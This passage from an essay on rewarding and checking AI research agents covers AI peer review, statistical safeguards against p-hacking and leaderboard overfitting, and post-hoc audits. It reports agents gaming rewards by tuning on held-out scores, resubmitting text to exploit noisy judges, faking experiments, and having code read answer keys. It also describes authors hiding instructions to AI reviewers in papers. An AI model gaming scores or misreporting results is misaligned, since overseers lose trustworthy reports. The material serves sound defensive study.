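When the team selected the manuscripts by hand, they checked that each idea suited the workshop, that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and that the formatting was right. Checking the code is part of checking soundness, so people had already done some of the reviewers' work. The team judged that one paper met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's. Sakana AI announced that the successful paper had scored higher than 55% of the human-authored ones, without mentioning the workshop's acceptance rate or the selection.

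### Good reviews and unreliable scores

AI models can already write better reviews than people. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews that well-paid experts wrote of 124 draft papers. Another AI model and former journal editors judged the reviews blind and preferred the AI ones, which also made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

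These reviews were meant to help authors revise their drafts, and nobody had optimised the drafts against the reviewer. A review can help an honest author and still be a poor basis for a reward. King and Worthington did not measure whether the revisions improved the papers, or what would happen if journals switched to AI reviews.

Scores vary widely between models. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) asked four models to review 200 articles that *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and 17 other journals had published that year. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. Published articles can have faults, so these recommendations weren't necessarily mistakes, but a reviewer that objects to every paper doesn't help anyone choose between them.

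Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article. The weakest model detected 17% of the flaws and the strongest 60.5%. The strongest appears to have done better than the *BMJ* reviewers, who found about 30% of the errors planted for them, though the two studies used different flaws and covered different fields.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers' scores correlated much more strongly with one another (0.49) than with human scores (0.15). It argues that human errors partly cancel out when several people review a paper, while AI reviewers tend to make the same errors. A trick that works on one model reviewer may work on every paper that model reviews, and often on other models too, whereas human reviewers may react to the same trick differently.

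### Writing for a model reviewer

Some developers put the model reviewer into the training loop. CycleResearcher, which Yixuan Weng and colleagues introduced in 2024, consists of a writer and a reviewer trained on real conference reviews to predict the scores human reviewers would give. The writer produces papers, the reviewer scores them, and training makes the writer more likely to produce text like the higher-scoring papers, after which the cycle can repeat. A reviewer that sees only the text will give an invented result the same reward as a real one if both are equally convincing.

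BadScientist, an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, tested this weakness by having an agent write papers without running real experiments. Model reviewers could give these papers favourable assessments, according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of such attacks. Jiang and colleagues also found that reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but scored it high enough for acceptance, so a reward based only on the score would not have reflected those concerns.

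Some human authors have used a cruder method, hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding such instructions in 17 preprints, including some to give only a positive review. They were in white or tiny type, which a person overlooks but a model reads. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that current models were still susceptible to hidden instructions. Conferences can ban these instructions and reject the papers they catch, but they can't easily ban rewriting, because many conferences let authors improve their prose with AI.

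Baumann and colleagues tested how much rewriting alone can raise a paper's review scores. They gave a language model the source files of 60 ICLR submissions, along with an AI review of each, and had it rewrite the papers without any new experiments. They tried 24 combinations of prompts, rewriting models and reviewing models. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more hedging and more words like "robust", but some made the paper less sound by adding interpretations that the experiments did not support.

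*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) describes an attack that rewrote only the abstract and achieved larger gains, of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. It succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the original AI review had suggested rejection. Soundness scores also rose, although the research was the same. Both reviewers are from their makers' smaller, cheaper model lines, and the attack may work less well on stronger ones.

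A model reviewer may also favour writing like its own. In the rewriting experiment, GPT models rewrote all the papers, and GPT reviewers tended to raise the papers' scores more than Claude did. The research group Epoch AI similarly found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. If a model with this preference provided the reward, training could move an agent away from better work.

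### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an August 2026 post by a team at Arcadia Impact, describes three AI safety projects in which small groups of Claude agents competed for the highest score. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions, each scored on a shared leaderboard. The researchers occasionally copied an agent's conversation and asked the copy what it was trying to do. An agent could lie, but the answers were often frank.

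In one project, AI agents tried to teach a language model made-up bundles of concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the missing ones. The score rose steadily. The researcher in charge knew the task well but missed the tricks that three agents had used, and reported that all the agents had done valuable work. One had abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor's. Another had stopped using the public test and was tuning its work directly against the held-out score. A third had decided that the held-out score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions, because only its best score counted. These tricks did not spoil the overall result.

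Another project succeeded by accident. The agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular cue, and make it survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they designed harder tests for themselves and eventually found a method that worked. The team considers the result correct and useful, and a rerun went much the same way.

The team reports that its best runs are generally those in which agents don't prioritise the score. This project is only weak support for that, because the agents could also test for themselves whether a backdoor had survived, an advantage that many research questions lack.

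The third project relied on model judges. The agents had to collect evidence that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions and write a blog post arguing that they were. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had worked out that the judges gave the same text different scores, so they kept resubmitting it in the hope of getting a high score by chance.

The researchers asked the agents to try new things, changed the weights in the score and gave them a human-written draft to build on. Each time, they went back to resubmitting. A longer rerun with a different Claude model and no interventions had the same result. The team suspects that asking for a one-sided argument made the behaviour more likely.

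The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, as in the earlier example of ten equally good runs. Giving each text the average of all its scores would make resubmission pointless, but the designer would also have to treat near-copies as the same text, or agents could avoid the averaging by changing a few words each time.

### Debate between models

Debate is meant to make a weak judge more reliable. In the version that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Only the model the judge picks as the winner earns the reward, so each model benefits from exposing the other's errors.

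Suppose one model defends a 200-page proof and another attacks it. The judge can't follow the whole proof, but the critic can point to a single step on page 117. If the defender breaks that step into smaller ones, the critic picks the one that fails, and they continue until the judge can check the disputed step. If a lie is easier to attack than to defend, honesty is the best strategy for both models, even though the judge couldn't have found the error alone. The method depends on this assumption.

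Debate has worked best when the answer is already available in a text. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, models debated questions about a story, and the judges could read only verified quotations from it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged claims about Covid-19 more accurately after a debate between two models than after advice from one. The debaters could draw on evidence that others had already gathered.

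A dishonest debater can also make an argument so complicated that nobody can find the error in it. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in which one model divides its claim into smaller claims, and its opponent only has to say how probable each one is, without finding the false one. They proved that honest arguments can win under these rules if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, considers it an open question how much AI assistance of this general kind can improve human evaluation of research.

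In Arcadia Impact's blog post project, part of the score came from a debate, and the same content scored 5.75 points in one debate and 3.0 in another. The agents ran debates on their own models to study the scoring, concluded that it was noisy, and went back to resubmitting. The topic was vague and the agents had to defend a fixed conclusion, so this is weak evidence against debate in general, but it shows that a debate can produce a score noisy enough to exploit.

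For empirical claims that need new data, lies can be easier to defend than to attack. Suppose an agent reports that a compound killed 90% of the tumour cells in a dish, when the real figure was 20%. The lie takes one sentence, but refuting it might take six weeks in a laboratory. An opponent who has only the paper can object that the result is surprising, but so are many real discoveries. The opponent would have a better chance of refuting the lie with access to the original records, if the agent could not alter them.

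Debate can also fail when both models are honest. One model could argue from the health records in the vitamin example that the vitamin halves the risk of a heart attack, and the other that people who take it exercise more. Both explanations predict the same records, so neither model can refute the other. A good debate would show the judge that the records can't settle the question, and the designer could then avoid rewarding a confident answer. The debaters might agree on which measurement would decide it, such as the heart attack rates of vitamin users and non-users who exercise equally, but someone would still have to collect the data.

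## Fixing the test before the result is known

Suppose the agent studying hospital stays rolled an eight-sided die to decide which of its eight analyses to run. If the drug does nothing, each analysis has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05, so the chance of a false positive is still 5%. If the agent runs all eight and reports the lowest p-value, the chance can be several times higher, even though the data and the analyses are the same.

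A test keeps its stated error rate only if the choice of analysis doesn't depend on the data used to test the hypothesis. The choice can depend on anything else, including theory, earlier experiments and other people's results. A designer can prevent that dependence by making the agent commit to a plan before the data exist, or by hiding existing data until it has committed. If an agent has to use the same data repeatedly, the designer can limit how much each query reveals about the data.

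### Preregistration and registered reports

Preregistration means recording the hypothesis and the planned analysis before seeing the data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the results whatever they are. Researchers then have less opportunity for selective analysis and much less to gain from it.

In 2021 Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, we would expect 44% if about half of the hypotheses were true. Even if every hypothesis were true, such tests would support only about 80% of them. Many of the registered reports were replications, and researchers may prefer the format for ideas they doubt, but these differences would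 have to be very large to explain a gap of 52 percentage points.

Preregistration protects a study because nobody can analyse data that don't exist yet, but agents often work with existing data. Miao and colleagues' agents fitted 100 models to a survey in about 15 minutes. An agent could do this and then file a plan describing the best model. The registry's time stamp would show when the agent filed the plan, but not whether it had already looked at the data. Human researchers can cheat in the same way with existing data, but it takes them far longer.

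An agent can also file 20 different plans and later mention only the one that worked. According to *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, one registry blocks near-duplicate plans and another makes every plan public after a delay, which helps readers find the other 19. Vague plans are another problem. In the immigration experiment, many of Claude Code's written plans didn't define what would count as support, so registering them would not have settled how to judge the results.

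### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

The same paper proposes a version of preregistration for studies in which a language model produces the data, for example by labelling texts. The researcher chooses the prompts and settings using current models, then registers them with a rule for which future models qualify. The researcher runs the study on the first qualifying model released afterwards, and so can't have tuned the prompts on that model.

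The researchers tested this on two tasks with no effect to find. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by a person or by AI. All the reviews were from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models read food diaries for two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories, as if testing a diet programme that had started in between. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. A combination counted as a successful hack if it led the model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or to pick the second day in at least 53% of the diaries.

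Most hacks failed on the next model, including 17 of 23 for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. The team also registered its own test in March 2026, six days before the next qualifying model came out, and six of the seven existing hacks failed on that model. Real effects that the researchers added to the diary data survived the change of model about as well as they survived a repeat with the same model.

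About a quarter of the hacks still carried over, but this is probably due more to the low threshold than to the protocol. A fair coin gives at least 53 heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. In the diary task, 24% of all valid results crossed the threshold, and 27% of the hacks crossed it again on the next model, so searching for a favourable prompt on the old model had gained almost nothing. Only two of the 184 valid results reached 59%, the level a conventional 5% test would require, and neither did so on the next model.

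The typical wait for a new model was about ten days, which is short for a human research project but long for an agent. The method also works only where a new model produces new data. The answers in a finished survey stay the same when a new model arrives, so an agent that had already searched them would know which analysis succeeds.

### Locking each analysis before the next data arrive

For data that already exist, someone else can hold them back and release them in batches. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* calls its version of this idea Lock Before Reveal. It works as follows:

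1. The agent chooses an analysis using only the data released so far.
2. The system locks that analysis.
3. The system releases the next batch, applies the locked analysis to it and permanently records the result.
4. The agent studies the new batch and may change its analysis for later ones.

After the last batch, the system combines the recorded results into one estimate. It uses each batch as evidence before the agent learns from it, so the agent can search freely without using a batch to choose the test applied to it.

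In the search described earlier, eleven language models saw the complete data and reported false positives in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments with no treatment effect. When the same models had to lock each analysis first, the rate was 5.4% to 7.9%. The average rate across all the models fell from 11.1% to 6.8%.

The remaining excess over 5% doesn't seem to come from the search. The models' first analyses, which they chose before seeing any outcomes, gave false positives in 7.5% of experiments. In a larger check with 2,000 new random assignments, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time.

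The usual way to search safely is to set some data aside for the search and use the rest for the test. With three of ten batches set aside, the final confidence intervals were on average 3.5% wider than with no adjustment. Lock Before Reveal made them 15% narrower, because every batch still counted as evidence.

The proof behind the method requires that the treatment is randomly assigned with known probabilities and that every batch estimates the same effect. An agent studying hospital stays could change which patient characteristics it adjusts for, but it couldn't switch to readmissions halfway through and average the two effects. If it noticed something odd about readmissions in the third batch, it could start a separate test on the remaining seven. Fixing the analysis therefore doesn't stop an agent from following up a surprise, as long as it tests the surprise on new data.

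### Test sets that agents query many times

Machine learning agents often check hundreds of methods against one test set, and they learn something about the hidden answers from each score. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers came from coin tosses, so no method can really do better than 50%. An agent submits 1,000 random answer sheets and sees the exact score of each. The best one will score about 51.6%. But if the agent flips every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then takes the majority answer to each question across all 1,000 sheets, the resulting sheet will score about 60%.

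If an agent fixes all its submissions in advance, the largest error grows very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) explains that when each submission can depend on earlier scores, the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so a hundred times as many submissions can make the error ten times as large.

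Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a reusable holdout to limit this. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the agent and the held-out data:

1. Set a tolerance, such as 4 percentage points, and a budget of corrections.
2. When the agent asks about a method, compute its score on the training data and on the held-out data.
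3. If the two scores differ by less than the tolerance, with some random noise added to it, return the training score.
4. Otherwise, return the held-out score with random noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

If a method scores 63% on the training data and 61% on the held-out data, the agent will usually get back 63%, which it already knew, so it learns almost nothing about the held-out data. If the held-out score is 50%, the agent gets back 50% with a little noise added and uses up one correction. The noise stops the agent from working out individual records by making small changes and watching the score.

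Dwork and colleagues tested this on random data with 10,000 training records, 10,000 held-out records and 10,000 attributes unrelated to the label. A simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. With ordinary use of the held-out set, the classifier's measured accuracy was over 63%, but its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points. In a second dataset, where 20 attributes carried some information, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

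The mathematical guarantee allows an enormous number of questions as long as few of them trigger a correction, but it requires a lot of data. For 1,000 questions, ten corrections and answers within 10 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, the main theorem requires about 17 million held-out records. Using fresh data for every question would take only about 530,000. The theorem requires less data than this method when there are many more questions. For a million questions, it requires about 28 million records, compared with 875 million for fresh data. The researchers' experiment used looser settings than the proof requires, and these worked well on the data they tried.

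Blum and Hardt's Ladder solves a narrower problem, which is to report the best score so far without letting participants inflate it:

1. Choose a step, such as 1 percentage point, and remember the best published score.
2. If a new submission beats that score by more than the step, publish its score, rounded to the nearest step.
3. Otherwise, repeat the old score.

Suppose the step is one point and the published score is 80%. A submission that scores 80.6% gets back 80%, and one that scores 81.3% gets back 81%. The published score can rise at most about 100 times, however many submissions the agent makes. In the coin-toss example, the agent would probably see the score change only once or twice, so it wouldn't know which answer sheets to reverse. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises the Ladder's worst-case error by only about a quarter, compared with the tenfold increase for an ordinary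 leaderboard. The drawback is that an agent making small but real improvements sees no progress until they add up to more than a step.

The rule assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer who runs nine copies of an agent that share their findings, as Anthropic's researchers did, should therefore treat them as one participant. Blum and Hardt describe a stricter version that uses one Ladder for each place in the ranking and doesn't assume one account per participant.

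The Ladder would have concealed most of the score changes that the weak-to-strong agents used to work out hidden labels. It would not have stopped the agents from using shortcuts in the maths and coding data, because the shortcuts produced large, real gains on the test set.

### Error budgets for a stream of hypotheses

An agent that tests thousands of hypotheses will report some false ones even if it analyses each one perfectly. One solution is an error budget, which divides the total allowed chance of a false finding among the tests. For example, the agent could test its first hypothesis at a significance level of 0.025 and halve the level for each later test. The levels never add up to more than 0.05, so the chance of any false finding stays below 5%. But the tenth hypothesis would need a p-value below 0.00005.

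Most fields can tolerate a few false findings if the rest are true. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported findings that are false. Online methods control this rate, or something close to it, while hypotheses arrive one at a time. In one method, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced in 2008, a test that finds nothing uses part of the agent's budget, and a discovery adds to it. If an agent starts with 0.05 and tests each hypothesis at a level of 0.01, every failure uses about 0.01, so about 0.01 remains after four failures. A discovery adds 0.05, enough for several more attempts. An agent with good hypotheses can therefore continue indefinitely, while one that guesses at random soon has to use very strict tests.

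An agent can exploit this by testing things it already knows. Confirming that tall people tend to weigh more than short ones would refill the budget, and the agent could then use it on wild guesses. A list with 90 such facts and 10 false new claims has a false discovery rate of 10%, but none of its new claims is true. A designer could prevent this by letting only new hypotheses refill the budget, but that would require a reliable measure of novelty.

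### Combining evidence with e-values

An agent may also run several experiments on a single hypothesis and decide after each one whether to continue. Ordinary p-values aren't valid in this case, because an agent that adds data until the p-value falls below 0.05 has much more than a 5% chance of a false positive.

An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 when the hypothesis of no effect is true. If there is no effect, an e-value can reach 20 at most 5% of the time, since a higher rate would push its average above 1. To keep the false-positive rate to at most *α*, the threshold is 1/*α*.

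E-values from successive experiments can be multiplied. Suppose the product so far is 6. If there is no effect and the next e-value averages at most 1 whatever happened before, the expected new product is at most 6. The agent can therefore check the product after every experiment and stop whenever it likes. If there is no effect, the chance that a product starting at 1 ever reaches 20 is still at most 5%. Because e-values average at most 1 when there is no effect, they can also serve as rewards.

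A formula called a calibrator turns a p-value into an e-value:

*e* = *κp*^(*κ* − 1), with *κ* between 0 and 1.

With *κ* = 0.5, this becomes 0.5/√*p*. If there is no effect, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average of 0.5/√*p* over that range is exactly 1. Three experiments might go as follows:

| Experiment | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
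| 2 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 5 | 62.5 |

The product passes the bar of 20 after the third experiment. A disappointing experiment counts against the hypothesis, since a p-value of 1 gives an e-value of 0.5 and halves the product. The freedom to stop at any time also requires stronger evidence, so a single experiment would need a p-value of 0.000625 or less to pass the bar alone.

The product is valid only if it includes every experiment. Suppose there is no effect and the agent drops every experiment with an e-value below 1. Each experiment's average contribution then rises from 1 to 1.25, and the expected product after ten experiments is 9.3, when it should be at most 1. Each experiment must also add new information. An agent that ran the same test on the same data twice could turn one p-value of 0.01 into a product of 25.

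### POPPER

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system of language model agents that tests hypotheses this way. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute their theories. One agent proposes an experiment after seeing only the names and descriptions of the columns in a database. A model judge checks that the experiment is relevant to the main hypothesis. Another agent writes and runs the analysis and returns a p-value. The system converts the p-value into an e-value, multiplies the running product by it, and either stops or starts another experiment.

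In one example, POPPER tested the hypothesis that a gene called ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use to signal. It allowed a false-positive rate of 10%, so the product had to reach 10. The first experiment looked for physical interactions between the relevant proteins and found none, so the product fell to 0.5. The second found that ZAP70's activity was correlated with that of interleukin-2 genes across tissues, which raised the product to 2.67. The fourth linked rare variants of ZAP70 to immune traits, and the final product was 30.78. The third experiment has no listed p-value, but the final product matches the other p-values if the third contributed a factor of 0.5.

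Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the columns of each dataset, which removes any real relationship.

| | Six-field collection | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| False positives without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Power | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |

On the interleukin-2 task, POPPER did about as well as nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians and was almost ten times as fast. Using Fisher's test, a traditional method, to combine the p-values gave false positives in 17% to 31% of cases. The agents' skill also mattered a lot. With the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5, POPPER had false-positive rates of 23% and 78% on the two collections where the team tried it.

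The product's guarantee depends on three assumptions. If the main hypothesis is false, every effect the experiments test for must also be absent. Each p-value must be valid given everything the agent has already seen. The decision to stop must be based only on results so far.

The first assumption is hard to meet. Tissues with many immune cells might show high activity of both ZAP70 and the interleukin-2 genes even if neither affects the other. The test would correctly detect this correlation, but it would wrongly count as evidence of regulation. Shuffling the columns also destroys such correlations, so the false-positive rates in the table don't measure how often they lead to false conclusions. Three of the researchers rated 90 proposed experiments and found that 77% followed strongly from the main hypothesis. The model judge's figure was 85%.

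The second assumption is that the agents' training did not involve the data. POPPER used well-known public biology databases, and a language model has probably been trained on papers about them. It may therefore be able to predict which tests are likely to succeed, even if it sees only the column names. Using new measurements would avoid this problem.

### How unusual is the reported analysis?

Sometimes many people have already analysed the data, so it is too late to hide them or enforce a plan. Miao and colleagues' m-value is meant for this situation. It measures how often a different defensible analysis of the same data would give such an extreme result, whereas a p-value measures how often different data would give one under the same analysis.

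The m-value is twice the share of analyses in a reference pool whose results are at least as low as the reported one, or twice the share whose results are at least as high, whichever is smaller. For example, if 1% of the analyses gave a result at least as low as the reported one, the m-value would be 0.02. If the reported analysis were a random draw from the pool, its m-value would be below 0.05 about 5% of the time.

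The researchers call building such a pool with AI agents Agentic Bootstrap. Their pool of 4,392 analyses of the immigration question cost about $100. The range containing the middle 95% of the estimates was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. For this question, the choice of analysis therefore created more uncertainty than sampling survey respondents did.

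The researchers then compared the pool with 897 analyses from 42 human teams. Of these, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of the pool, and 1.8% in the most extreme 1%. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human analyses fell in the most extreme 5%, compared with 16.7% of the agents' analyses. One team's estimate was more than 12 standard errors below zero, so its p-value was practically zero, but its m-value was 0.03.

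These numbers are consistent with selective reporting by the human teams, but a small m-value doesn't prove it. About 20% of the human analyses used kinds of statistical model that the agents never tried, which could also explain some of the extreme results. The pool depends on the agents and prompts that produced it, though this may be a minor problem. When a different agent was used to build the pool, 93% of the human analyses stayed on the same side of the 0.05 m-value threshold.

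The m-value is better as a warning than as a reward. If nearly all the agents failed to adjust for an important difference between countries, the one analysis that adjusted for it might look extreme. Rewarding agents for typical results would discourage this kind of improvement.

### Rewarding the correct test: Fisher-R1

Another option is to train agents to choose suitable tests, whether or not the results are significant. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 8,642 simulated datasets. Each came with a research question and a hidden answer, the p-value from a suitable analysis. Some datasets contained no effect, and others had outliers or missing values that would mislead a careless analyst.

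The reward depends on how close the agent's p-value, *p̂*, is to the correct one, *p*\*. The system first converts both into z-scores, which measure how many standard errors a result lies from zero, because the difference between 0.1 and 0.001 means much more than the difference between 0.6 and 0.501. The reward is then

0.9 × exp(−|*z*(*p̂*) − *z*(*p*\*)|) + 0.1 × *C*,

where *C* is 1 if the agent reaches the right verdict on significance and 0 otherwise. The formula caps z-scores at 5, and the agent gets nothing if it runs no code or gives no readable answer.

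Suppose the correct p-value is 0.03. An agent that reports 0.04 earns a reward of about 0.90. One that reports 0.2 misses the effect and earns 0.37. One that reports 0.001 reaches the right verdict but earns only 0.39, because it exaggerates the evidence. If the correct p-value is 0.6, the agent gets the full reward for reporting 0.6, so it has no reason to prefer positive findings.

The team tested the trained models on 425 tasks from real research and teaching materials. Training with this reward evidently helped the larger model on the harder tasks, where it got both the verdict and the approximate p-value right 33.0% of the time, up from 23.7% before training. GPT-5.4 scored 30.5%.

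The reward covers one hypothesis at a time, with no correction for testing several. An agent could analyse 20 outcomes correctly, earn the full reward for each and then publish only the significant one. The method also needs an answer key, which is available for simulated data but not for a real discovery, so a designer would still need the other safeguards once the trained agent starts doing research.

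### Biased data and trivial claims

None of these methods can correct biased data. Suppose an agent preregisters a comparison of people who take the vitamin with people who don't, then runs it on records from three hospitals. If the vitamin takers at all three hospitals also exercise more, each hospital's records might give a p-value of 0.001. The product of the e-values would be about 3,950, far above the bar of 20. The test would correctly reject the hypothesis that both groups have heart attacks at the same rate, but the vitamin might still do nothing. The m-value would not reveal the problem, because no analysis in the pool could adjust for exercise that nobody had recorded. Lock Before Reveal avoids this bias only because it requires random assignment to the treatment.

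A correct test can also support a trivial claim. An agent could preregister that tall people weigh more than short ones, choose the right test and collect overwhelming evidence, and almost every other defensible analysis would give the same result. The claim would pass every safeguard in this section but would deserve no reward.

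## Checking afterwards: logs, reruns and replication

Suppose an agent reports that a new drug shortens hospital stays, with a p-value of 0.03. Nobody set aside any test data or made the agent commit to an analysis in advance, so anyone deciding whether to believe the result has to check it afterwards. They can read the agent's log, rerun its code, have someone else analyse the same data, or replicate the study on new patients.

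### Four checks

The table lists the checks from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Check | Faults it can expose | Faults it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read the trace log | Fabricated results; analyses left out of the paper | Bugs; anything the log doesn't record |
| Rerun the code | Reported numbers that the code doesn't produce | Bugs, because the same code repeats them |
| Repeat the analysis independently | Coding errors; results that depend on one unusual choice | Chance patterns and bias in the data |
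| Replicate on new data | Chance findings; bias, if the new data don't share it | The reason the original result was wrong |

If a paper reports a p-value of 0.03 and the agent's log contains no analysis with that result, the agent invented the number or took it from somewhere else. If the log contains eight analyses and the paper mentions only one, the agent reported selectively. If the agent's program accidentally swapped the treated and untreated patients, a rerun would swap them again and return the same p-value, but someone who wrote a new program from the paper's description would probably get a different answer.

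Even a correct analysis will find a chance pattern if the data contain one. Replication on new patients guards against this, because a drug that does nothing has only a 5% chance of producing another significant result. But replication may not reveal bias. If doctors at both hospitals gave the drug mainly to healthier patients, the replication could succeed even if the claim were false.

Replicating a study doesn't remove the need to check the agent's logs and rerun its code. A failed replication casts doubt on the finding but doesn't show whether the agent invented data, wrote faulty code or had bad luck. A developer who wants to train the next version differently needs to know which it was, and the log is the best place to look.

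People rarely carry out even the less demanding checks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a study in which researchers requested data and code for 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%. It also cites an agent that tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. Some of those concerns may be mistaken, but few human researchers would have attempted 111 reproductions.

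### How much the log helps

Luo and colleagues, who showed that two research agents choose experiments by their test scores, also measured how much easier such faults are to find with the log. They studied four faults: choosing easy datasets, training on test data, misusing metrics, and selecting results by test score. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the projects from either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

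| What the judge saw | Correct verdicts | Faulty projects caught | Sound projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With only the paper, the judge did about as well as chance. Adding the logs and code helped it detect all four faults. For selection by test score, it caught 67% of faulty projects, up from 32%, while false alarms hardly changed, probably because the log lists the experiments that the paper leaves out.

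The researchers planted some of the faults in existing projects, because training on test data and misuse of metrics were rare or absent in the agents' own work. To plant the first, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, then edited the logs to match. An agent that had learned to hide a fault might leave fewer traces. But the judge was a small model from 2025, and a current one would probably do better.

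The 30% false-alarm rate matters most when few papers are faulty. Suppose the judge audits 1,000 papers using their logs and code, and its error rates stay the same.

| Papers that are faulty | Papers flagged | Flagged papers that are faulty | Cleared papers that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 324 | 12% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 542 | 72% | 24% |
| 84% | 706 | 93% | 62% |

If 5% of 1,000 papers are faulty, the judge catches 39 of the 50 faulty ones but also flags 285 sound ones. Rejecting every flagged paper would therefore mostly reject good work. Clearance is more informative, since it lowers the chance of a fault from 5% to 1.6%. An audit like this is useful for deciding which papers to examine more closely, but not which to reject.

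The bottom row uses the share of papers that failed the strict integrity check in *Into the Unknown*. In such a collection, a flag would nearly always be right, but most of the cleared papers would also be faulty. A designer needs a rough estimate of the base rate to interpret a flag or a clearance, and can get one by thoroughly checking a random sample.

### 936 agents in 35 laboratories

The largest study so far of agents checking one another's research is a preprint from November 2026, *A Society of AI Scientists*, by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues. It describes 936 agents that worked for twelve weeks in 35 laboratories and produced 936 studies with code and data. The figures below come from Maier (2026), *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. People chose the topics and supplied computers and money, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most experiments trained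 or examined small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. This makes fabrication and misattribution much easier to detect. When agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. The ledger can't show whether the code that produced a number measured the right thing.

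Before publishing, 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory also publicly corrected their own claims, making 32 corrections in total. Negative results eventually earned the same credit as positive ones, and 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. In the ordinary psychology papers discussed earlier, 96% supported the first hypothesis. Weak hypotheses could explain part of the difference, but these agents evidently did not hide most of their failures.

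In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65. Its referees, who read only the text, caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. But they made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions openly discussed the limitation. The agent that edited the journal concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". If their verdicts set the reward, an agent would earn more by not mentioning a weakness.

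Checks that used the code worked much better. During a pause in refereeing, the editor read the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious problem in each. One program looked up the answer key, one gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

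A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the submitted data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. About half of the major criticisms were therefore right about the conclusion, and running the programs could identify them.

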